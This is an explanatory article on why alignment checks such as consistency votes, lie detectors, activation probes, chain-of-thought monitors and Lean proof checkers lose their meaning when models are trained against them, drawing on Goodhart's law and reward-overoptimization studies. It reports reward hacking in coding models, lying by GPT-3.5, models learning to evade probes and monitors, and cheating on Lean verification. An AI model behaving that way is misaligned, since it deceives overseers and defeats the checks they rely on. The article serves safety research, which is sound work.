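# What happens to alignment checks when AI models are trained to pass them

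## What a check is and why training can change its meaning

An alignment check is an indirect test of an AI model. Developers often cannot directly observe whether a model is honest or whether its answer is correct, so they look for a sign, such as agreement between answers. For example, a developer might ask a language model the same question in several different wordings ("When did the bridge open?", "In which year could people first cross the bridge?"). If the model answers 1932 every time, the developer takes this as evidence that it has learned the date. If the answers differ, the developer suspects that the model is guessing.

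Suppose the developer then trains the model by rewarding it whenever its answers match. The model can earn the reward by learning the correct date, or by settling on one date, right or wrong, and repeating it however the question is worded. After enough of this training, the answers may agree on nearly every question, including those the model gets wrong, so the developer learns little from seeing them agree.

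A check is any test whose result people take as a sign of a property they cannot observe directly. A training target is a quantity that training rewards or penalises, so that the model changes to improve it. In the example, the same test served first as a check and then as a training target. If the developer had kept its results out of training, the test would have remained what researchers call a held-out check.

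### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build it in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually followed more probable. In fine-tuning, developers continue this training on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, some procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody shows the model how to earn the reward, and training reinforces whatever happened to raise the score.

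Developers can score computer code by running it against automatic tests, but they usually rely on judgement to score qualities such as helpfulness. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which labellers choose the better of two responses, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and the second model's score becomes the reward. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, the model criticises and rewrites its own responses using written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. A reward model trained partly on an AI judge's preferences then scores further responses.

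Each of these scores is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes the proxy in the leading alignment training methods as whether an output looks good to a human or AI judge. An output can score well on a proxy without being good, as when a program passes its tests but doesn't work. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting such flaws in the measurement instead of doing the intended task. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces several cases that OpenAI found in its own coding models. One model returned the values that the tests expected. Another decompiled solution files that someone had accidentally left in the working environment.

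Developers commonly add a term to the reward that holds the model near its starting point. In the form that Cundy and Gleave use, training maximises

J(y, x) = R(y, x) − β D_KL(π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x))

where y is a response to the text x, R is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model and β is a number that the developers choose. The last part is the KL penalty. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities lie apart: it is the average, over the responses that the new model gives, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). If the new model always gives a response that the reference model gave half the time, the divergence is about 0.7. If the reference model gave that response once in a hundred times, the divergence is about 4.6. A large β therefore makes it costly for the model to move towards responses that the reference model would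 hardly ever have produced, whether these are better answers or new ways to exploit the reward.

### Agreement between outputs

Consistency checks compare a model's answers with one another, across repeated samples, different wordings or logically related questions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) studied repeated samples in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. For each question, they drew forty chains, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the reasoning varied, and kept the most common final answer.

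One of their questions is how far apart the two stops are on a 60-mile bicycle trip if the first comes after 20 miles and the second comes 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM model took the most likely word at each step, it answered 40 miles. Two of the sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting 20 and 15 from 60, the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples that gave the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so low agreement could be a sign that the model was unsure.

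Their explanation is that a hard problem usually allows several routes to its correct answer, while faulty reasoning leads to many different wrong answers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same account, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that voting can succeed even for a model that is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are diverse. If the other 70% of the samples are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 7% of the vote and the correct answer wins easily. But if 40% of the samples share the same wrong answer, that answer wins. So agreement is informative because the wrong answers happen to vary.

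Wang and colleagues did not train or fine-tune any model for these experiments. They used agreement for selection, meaning they picked among finished outputs. They suggested, as future work, that developers could use the method to produce better fine-tuning data. A developer who did this would turn agreement from a check into a training target.

### Detectors of deception

A lie detector for a language model is any tool that scores how likely a response is to be deceptive. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built one that needs no access to the model's internals. They counted an answer as a lie if it was false and the model gave the correct answer under ordinary prompting, which separates lies from honest mistakes. After a suspected lie, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it. Some mentioned lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"),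 some were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. A simple statistical classifier then estimated from the answers whether the earlier statement was a lie.

The classifier learned from lies that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, told when instructed to. On new questions, it separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly. In role-play scenarios where the model had a reason to lie but was not told to, such as selling dogs of a sickly breed, the area under the curve was 0.76. This figure is the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model directly did not work, because GPT-3.5 never admitted that it had just lied.

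Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly understand why unrelated questions help detect lies. They found that the detector's score closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, which suggests that the questions picked up a disposition that lasted beyond the single false statement. The models had also never been rewarded for answering these questions as an honest model would. The experiments did not cover lies that arise as a by-product of reinforcement learning, but Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that lie detection would let developers reward honesty during training.

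Developers with access to a model's internals can use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output). Cundy and Gleave's probe reads them at a middle layer, at the end of the response, and returns a probability that the response is deceptive. The developer sets a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive responses that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of truthful responses that do. A lower threshold raises both. When Cundy and Gleave let the false positive rate rise from 0 to 25%, the true positive rate went from about 35% to 99.8%. Probes are informative because activations differ between truthful and deceptive responses, and ordinary training, which scores only the response, does not reward a model for making the activations behind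 a lie resemble those behind a true statement.

The chain of thought is a more readable sign. Pacchiardi and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to think before lying about the capital of Spain. It wrote that the capital was Madrid and that it was supposed to lie, then gave Berlin as its public answer. Anyone who reads the reasoning can see the lie, and developers use monitors to do this reading. A monitor is a system, usually another model, that reads a model's reasoning, actions or outputs and flags misbehaviour. Mowshowitz's case for such monitors is that, by default, a model has no reason to keep its plan out of its reasoning. The reasoning helps the model reach an answer, and as long as nobody scores how the reasoning looks, training does not discourage incriminating passages.

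### Verification steps

A verification step tests an answer after the model has produced it. An ordinary program may do this by running the model's code, or a separate model may grade the solutions. Wang and colleagues mention earlier work using a separate model, in which researchers trained a "verifier" to rank candidate solutions to math problems and solved substantially more of them than with fine-tuning alone. In self-verification, the model checks or grades its own work, for instance by rereading a proof or reporting whether it finished a task.

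Such steps are informative for two reasons. First, checking is often easier than solving. Someone who has found that x equals 3 can put 3 back into the equation and see whether it holds. Second, a wrong answer gets through only if the check fails too, so a check helps most when its errors differ from the solver's. Self-verification is weaker in this respect, because the misconception that caused an error may also lead the model to approve it. It is weaker still against deliberate falsehood. In experiments by Pacchiardi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 stood by its lies in more than 80% of cases when questioned further, although it had not been told to. But as long as no reward depends on the verdict, training does not push the model to grade itself leniently.

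### From Goodhart's remark to a rule for training AI

The general worry about turning signs into targets comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by the quantity of money in order to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had followed its country's national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked at a 1975 conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* in the conference volumes.

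In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. He had been struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for exactly the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He says this happens because the people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and because the authorities, who want to show success, may also adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation they notice.

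The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. For example, in an American experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and they taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. A score on that test could no longer show how much a pupil had learned in general.

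Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to inspecting AI systems in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Item 27 concerns a developer who optimises a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts, meaning thoughts that conflict with what its developers intend. According to Yudkowsky, this optimisation partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". Researchers now call the second outcome obfuscation, in which misbehaviour continues but the signs that a check relies on disappear. Yudkowsky concludes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", where interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.

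Mowshowitz turned this description into a prohibition in 2025, prompted by an OpenAI experiment with a monitor that read a model's chain of thought. In his terms, an AI produces an output X by a method M, and people analyse M with a technique T. He argues that developers should train only on X, never on M or T, because they use T to detect misbehaviour and a model trained against T will learn to defeat it. He also warns that indirect pressure may have a similar effect. If developers use a monitor to find flaws in a training environment and repair only those flaws, they may still steer the model towards misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

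The rule covers less than Goodhart's remark. It clearly applies to probes and monitors of reasoning, but it does not forbid a reward for agreement between final answers, because those are outputs. Goodhart's remark applies to such agreement as much as to money. A model's written verdict on its own work could count as output or as method, depending on how the developer separates the two.

People also use "Goodhart's law" for two different kinds of failure. Goodhart's own wording describes a loss of information, in which a regularity that people relied on breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a failure of results, in which people use a metric to improve a system until further optimisation is ineffective or harmful. A developer who trains on a check therefore has to ask separately whether the model improved and whether a pass is still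 informative. A model rewarded for agreeing with the most common answer may well answer more questions correctly than before, because that answer is often right, while its agreement no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The developer has to compare the model's answers with known correct ones before and after training to answer the first question, and measure how often right and wrong answers each pass after training to answer the second.

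## When passing a check is evidence and when it is not

A check is evidence of a property if things that have the property pass more often than things that lack it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of new information, makes this exact. For a model that may be aligned (it pursues what its developers intend) or misaligned, the rule reads

P(aligned | pass) / P(misaligned | pass) = [P(aligned) / P(misaligned)] × [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)]

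where P(aligned | pass) is the probability that a model is aligned given that it passed. The left side is the odds of alignment after a pass. On the right, the odds before the test are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Suppose that 90% of aligned models pass. If 30% of misaligned models also pass, the ratio is 3 and a pass triples the odds. If 90% of misaligned models pass, the ratio is 1 and a pass carries no information.

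The likelihood ratio depends on how developers produced the models as well as on the test. A ratio measured on models that were never trained on the test may not hold for models that were.

### Selecting models and training them

Matt MacDermott showed how much this can matter in a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In his example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and 10% of them work. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. But the test is easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails it has almost the same weights as another misaligned model that passes.

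Suppose the developer uses the test only for selection. They pick an idea at random, train a model without the test, and discard the model if it fails. Out of 100 runs, 10 produce aligned models, and 9 of these pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, and 9 of these also pass, so half of the 18 passing models are aligned. The developer needs about 5.6 training runs for each pass.

Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalise failing the test. Training can then turn each failing model into a similar model that passes, without making it aligned. All 100 models would pass, but only 10 would be aligned, the same number as without the test. MacDermott thinks this is the probable outcome, though he notes that nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training. The 50% figure for selection, by contrast, follows mathematically from the set-up.

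He compares the two methods to two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do so probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money.

MacDermott's example assumes that the penalty never makes a misaligned model aligned. Suppose instead that training makes every failing model pass, and that of the misaligned models that would have failed, 60% become aligned and 40% stay misaligned but learn to pass. There were 81 such models out of 100, so 48.6 become aligned, in addition to the 10 that already were. The chance of alignment is now 58.6%, higher than with selection, and the developer needs only one run. But every misaligned model also passes, so the test's likelihood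 ratio is 1.

The developer's confidence now depends on the 60% figure, which the test cannot measure because all 100 models pass whatever the figure is. The table shows how much the developer's confidence changes with it. The last column adds another test with the same error rates, which the developer has kept out of training.

| Failing misaligned models that training makes aligned | Models that pass the test used in training | Aligned models among these | Aligned models among those that also pass the untouched test |
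|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| 50% | 100% | 50.5% | 90% |
| 60% | 100% | 58.6% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% | 91% | 99% |

If training repaired 60% of the failures, the odds of alignment before the untouched test are 58.6 to 41.4, or about 1.4. Multiplying by that test's likelihood ratio of 9 gives 12.7, a probability of about 93%. With many runs, the developer can also use the untouched test to estimate the repaired share. About 57% of models would pass it if training repaired 60% of the failures, and 18% if it repaired none. In his post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant recommends this split, with one proxy for optimising and another, whose errors are independent, for estimating the true value. He compares it to setting aside some data for testing.

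The 93% figure assumes that the tests are independent among misaligned models and among aligned models. Within each group, models that learned to pass the training test must be no more likely than the others to pass the untouched one. The 32.4 models that merely learned to pass may well break this assumption. If half of them, rather than a tenth, pass the untouched test, the probability of alignment falls from 93% to about 76%. If they all pass it, the probability is 61%, barely higher than before the test.

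Two tests can share weaknesses even when they look different. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda on training a model against a probe. Nanda expects that developers can probably train a new probe for evaluation afterwards if the original stays fixed. If they keep retraining the probe while they train the model, he fears the model's internal representations will become hard for any probe to read. Developers could investigate this by taking models with known misbehaviour, training them against one detection method, and measuring how much worse other methods become at catching the remaining misbehaviour.

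### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law failures into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal types, so these also affect a check that developers keep out of training. Causal failure requires an intervention on the system, such as training, and adversarial failure requires an agent with its own goals.

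Regressional failure comes from noise. Manheim and Garrabrant write the metric as M = G + noise, where G is the true goal. A model with a very high score probably has a high G, but it has probably also been lucky. If G and the noise both average zero and have the same variance, a model that scores 4 has an expected G of only 2. The 9 misaligned models that passed MacDermott's test without being trained to pass it are a simple case. Garrabrant calls regressional failure the most benign type, because the highest-scoring option is still the best choice on average, even though its score exaggerates its quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests correcting the estimate with Bayes' rule.

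This reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the noise follows a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Huge errors are much more common when the noise follows a power law. If the noise also has a thicker tail than the goal, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so choosing a higher score tends to give a worse result.

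In extremal failure, optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant points out that Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where someone fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases from those where the system itself behaves differently at the extreme. A consistency check is vulnerable to both. A developer may establish that agreement indicates accuracy among models that agree with themselves on 50% to 80% of questions, and then train a model until it agrees on 99%, a level the earlier measurements don't cover.

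Causal failure explains the fall from 50% to 10% in MacDermott's example. In the simplest version, metric manipulation, somebody sets the metric directly without changing the goal, like a teacher who changes pupils' grades. In a second version, somebody intervenes on a link between the goal and the metric. For example, whether a model is lying affects its activations, which determine a probe's score. If training changes the activations while the model goes on lying, the score no longer depends on whether it is lying. In a third version, somebody intervenes on a common cause of the goal and the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may rise, and pupils may even be better off, but the scores are likely to correlate less than before.

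Garrabrant recognises causal failure by the fact that it disappears when people choose cases where the metric is already high instead of causing it to rise. Selection in MacDermott's example meets this condition. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good example of causal failure in AI, and he thought such errors were easy to avoid. Training a model against a probe is now an obvious candidate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes another. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to score length, and the model trained with it then writes longer answers that are no better.

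Adversarial failure takes two main forms. In the first, the authority creates the incentive to game the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant name this form after a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. Reinforcement learning on a check is similar, since it rewards whatever produces a pass. In the second, the agent already has a goal that conflicts with the authority's and exploits its knowledge of the metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this second form in 2022 because its models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold once models became capable of them.

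Keeping a check out of training therefore protects it against causal failure, but a misaligned model that recognises the check and knows how to pass may still do so. Garrabrant suggests keeping metrics secret from the agents they measure, though he doubts this would work against a superintelligent agent.

### Objections to the example

MacDermott's calculation assumes that the ideas on the developer's list are independent draws. One commenter on his post objected that they are probably correlated, since alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas will work, or hard, in which case almost none will. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first run still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if one model fails and the next passes, the failure cancels the pass and the chance is back to 10%. After two failures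 and a pass, it is about 1%. The reply was that selection helps whenever some ideas work and others do not, and that even if alignment is easy, it is unlikely that every idea will work. Both points are right, but the calculation shows that a developer must count the failures, because a pass after twenty failed attempts is weaker evidence than a pass on the first try unless the ideas are independent.

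Real developers also search adaptively, using the scores of earlier models to decide what to try next, and they usually look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first pass. MacDermott accepts this but answers that their search still involves a good deal of trial and error, and that in ordinary machine learning, overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. His 50% is therefore the limiting case of blind search, and a check gradually becomes less informative as developers reuse it.

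The base rate may be much lower than 10%, and the test much worse. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. MacDermott concedes that this would be bleak, but notes that several decent, independent detectors could match one excellent detector. Seven tests with a likelihood ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by 128 and bring the chance to about 56%. The tests would have to be independent in the sense described above, which gets harder to arrange with each added test. His main argument was that a developer who detects misalignment can discard the model and try a different idea, rather than having to stop building AI or train against the detector.

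A reply to his post raised the more fundamental objection that a model trained without a particular test is not a neutral starting point, because ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment tests, positively or negatively. To compare two ways of training, the reply multiplies the odds of alignment after each one by the test's likelihood ratio after that training. By this measure, training on a test can be the better choice even if it makes the test uninformative, as long as it raises the odds of alignment by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio. In the case where training repaired 60% of the failures, the ratio fell from 9 to 1, but the odds of alignment before any test rose almost thirteenfold.

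The reply also questions how much the close neighbours in MacDermott's example prove. Suppose the rest of the training objective gives misaligned models that fail the test a 10-unit advantage over close neighbours that pass it, perhaps because circumventing the test makes a model worse at its other tasks. A 1-unit penalty for failing will then change little. Early in training, a model may also be too weak to fake a pass, so the penalty may help to form good dispositions that persist once the model can fake one. Cost can also favour training on the test, because a developer whose runs each cost billions of dollars may be unable to afford to discard five models for every one kept.

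Whether it is better to train on a test or hold it back therefore depends on how the penalty affects failures. MacDermott's conclusion holds if the penalty mostly leaves failures in place but undetected, and the reply's holds if it mostly fixes them. A developer who trains on the test needs evidence about which of these happened, and that test can no longer provide it.

Training can also make a pass evidence against alignment. If developers penalise models for admitting mistakes, a well-meaning model that admits a few small errors may be less likely to pass than a misaligned one that never admits any. The likelihood ratio would then be below 1.

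### What a check needs to survive training

A check stays informative under training only if models that lack the property it tests for keep failing it. Passing without the property must therefore be impossible, or harder to learn than the property itself. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* uses the term "robust-to-training transparency" for tools that read a model's internals and still give correct answers after developers train on their output. If such a tool found that a model cared about gold coins, and developers penalised the model for that finding, the tool would keep reporting it until the model stopped caring about gold coins.

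Machine-checked proof is the clearest case of a check that meets the condition. In the programming language Lean, people can state theorems and write proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. A presentation titled *Lean* gives the example of proving that 3 is odd, which requires a whole number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts a proof that supplies 1 and rejects one that supplies 2. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof to a cryptographic certificate, which anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it.

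If the proof checker's kernel is correct, no invalid proof passes, however hard its author tries to get it through. A pass therefore has an infinite likelihood ratio in favour of the proof being valid, and training cannot reduce it. Developers can reward a model for passing and still rely on the result. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained this way to find proofs. According to Nature Asia, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

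The guarantee covers only what the kernel checks, and software around the kernel can let invalid proofs through. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command that searches for proof steps could report success even though the kernel had not checked a finished theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model whose reward came mainly from Lean's verification. Its developers found nine patterns of cheating in code that compiled without proving the theorem, and they added a program to compare each submission's structure with the original problem's.

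The kernel can also contain errors. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that on July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled certain data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a proof of a plain falsehood and reported the bug, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour.

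Lean has several independently written kernels, and disagreements between them expose bugs that neither would catch alone, according to slides from Lean (2026). But a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers at once, as Kumar demonstrated with the independent checker nanoda, according to a release note from Lean (2026). Kumar's proof illustrates the independence problem, since two checkers with unrelated faults can still fail together if someone searches for an input that defeats both.

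A valid proof may also prove the wrong theorem. If someone writes a definition incorrectly, the kernel will verify a different statement from the one people care about. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* is a $256 bet from September 2026 that covers both kinds of flaw. Max and Thomas disagree about whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of a seemingly significant result will withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention. The proof must pass Comparator, a tool that checks submissions against a trusted statement of the theorem. Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and Lean is an attractive source of rewards. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts will notice quickly because they can export a suspicious proof as inert data and inspect it in many ways, and a trick that fools one tool tends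 to fail against another.

People can fix all of these flaws the same way, by stating what a correct kernel must do, finding the error and repairing it. Nobody has a comparable formal definition of honesty that a program could check. Checks on honesty therefore have to meet the weaker condition that passing dishonestly is harder to learn than being honest.

The design of a check can affect whether passing it is evidence. A model that trains on twenty fixed addition problems can pass by memorising the answers. If the developer draws fresh problems from the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, learning to add is easier than memorising all the sums. It is much less certain how hard it is to cheat on a check for honesty. A model trained against a lie detector can pass by telling the truth or by changing the activations that accompany its lies. Which is easier depends on how accurate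 the detector is, how much reward lying earns, and how far training lets the model move from its starting point. The same detector may therefore produce honesty in one training run and evasion in another.

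## How much optimisation a check survives

MacDermott's example covers only a test that developers never trained on and a test that every model has learned to pass. Many real checks fall between the two. A developer may stop training against a check early, use it only to choose among candidates, or occasionally look at its results and adjust the next run. Researchers have measured the effect of such partial optimisation on reward models, which developers openly optimise against, and on test sets, which they are not supposed to optimise against.

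### Optimising against a reward model

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the classic experiment for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed to score a huge number of answers, and human labels cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, as the answers' true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict the labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

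They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score serves as the reward. For both, the researchers measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold score R, counted from the starting model's average, followed these curves:

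best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how fast true quality improves at first, and β how fast further optimisation erodes the gain. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data on up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

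One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge". With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The average over many questions follows the curve neatly, but single questions do not. For example, with 30,000 samples the proxy picked a pothole for this riddle, which got a high gold score.

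The formulas also show why selection is the gentler method in practice. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, reaching that point takes far more samples. If the peak came at 100 samples, the whole gain would be lost only at about five million. Divergence does not slow in this way under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

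The methods gave much more similar results when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores instead of equal distances, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. So part of the difference between selecting on a check and training on it comes from how far the developer pushes the score. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

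Before the curve peaks, a higher proxy score still indicates a better model, although the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. After the peak, the model gets worse while the proxy score keeps rising, so a developer needs another measure of the model's quality to locate the peak.

### How many true labels the developer has

Later experiments found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the truth. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-n test with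 up to 405 samples. The standard model gave its chosen answers higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's choices lowest of the three sets.

The 2022 experiments showed that more labels help, but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their mathematical model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. If the optimised model stays within a divergence K of the starting model, the average gain in true quality is at most

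σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and M comparisons can inform the developer about at most 2M answers. Whichever is smaller, the permitted distance or the logarithm of the amount of data, sets the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 roughly doubles the distance a developer can usefully travel and raises the limit on the gain by about 40%.

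They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score each proxy allowed closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to M or the square root of M fitted badly. They tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of samples that approximates reinforcement learning, and left training the model itself to future work.

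### How a check leaks without being trained on

A developer who never trains on a check can still optimise against it. Suppose they run a held-out test, see a score of 82%, change the mix of training data, see 84% and keep the change. The improvement may be real, or the new mix may happen to suit these test items. Either way, the model now reflects some information about the test, because the developer used the score to choose the training data. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, because each analysis depends on the results of earlier ones.

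In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 variables, each a random number, and a random label of +1 or −1. Because the variables were unrelated to the labels, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

An imaginary analyst searches 10,000 variables for useful ones by averaging the product of each variable and the label. Chance alone typically moves this average about 0.01 away from zero. The analyst keeps a variable only if its average is at least 0.01 from zero, on the same side, in both the training set and the held-out set. About 500 variables still pass by luck, and their averages in the held-out set lie about 0.015 from zero.

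The analyst then adds up 500 of these variables, reversing the sign of those with negative averages, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. In the held-out set, the total averages about 500 × 0.015, or 7.5, in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about √500, or 22. If the total is normally distributed, its sign matches the label about 63% of the time. Dwork and colleagues measured an accuracy of over 63% on both sets. The analyst had used the held-out set only to verify findings, but had run 10,000 queries on it before computing the final score.

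### The reusable holdout

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the held-out data. The developer submits a query, such as the accuracy of a candidate model. The program computes the answer on both the training and held-out data, then compares the difference with a threshold plus random noise. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training answer, and the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering queries when the budget runs out.

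If the threshold is four percentage points, ignoring the noise in it, a model that scores 80% on the training data and 78% on the held-out data gets the answer 80%. A model that scores 85% on the training data and 76% on the held-out data gets an answer near 76%, such as 76.6%, and the budget falls, for example from 20 to 19.

In the simulation, a variable's training and held-out averages rarely differ by more than 0.04, so Thresholdout nearly always returns the training average. The analyst therefore chooses variables using the training data alone. By the same arithmetic as before, the resulting classifier scores about 70% on the training data but only about 50% on the held-out data, which did not influence the choice of variables. This gap exceeds the threshold, so Thresholdout returns an answer near 50%.

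Error can build up faster when the developer chooses each query after seeing earlier answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives worst-case rates for k queries on n examples. The error grows as √(log k / n) if the developer fixes all the queries in advance, and as √(k/n) if each query can depend on earlier exact answers. Adding suitable noise to the answers reduces the second rate to k^(1/4)/√n. The table applies these formulas to 10,000 examples. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the growth down each column matters more than the individual values.

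| Queries | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, exact answers | Adaptive, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 3 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 10 points | 3.2 points |
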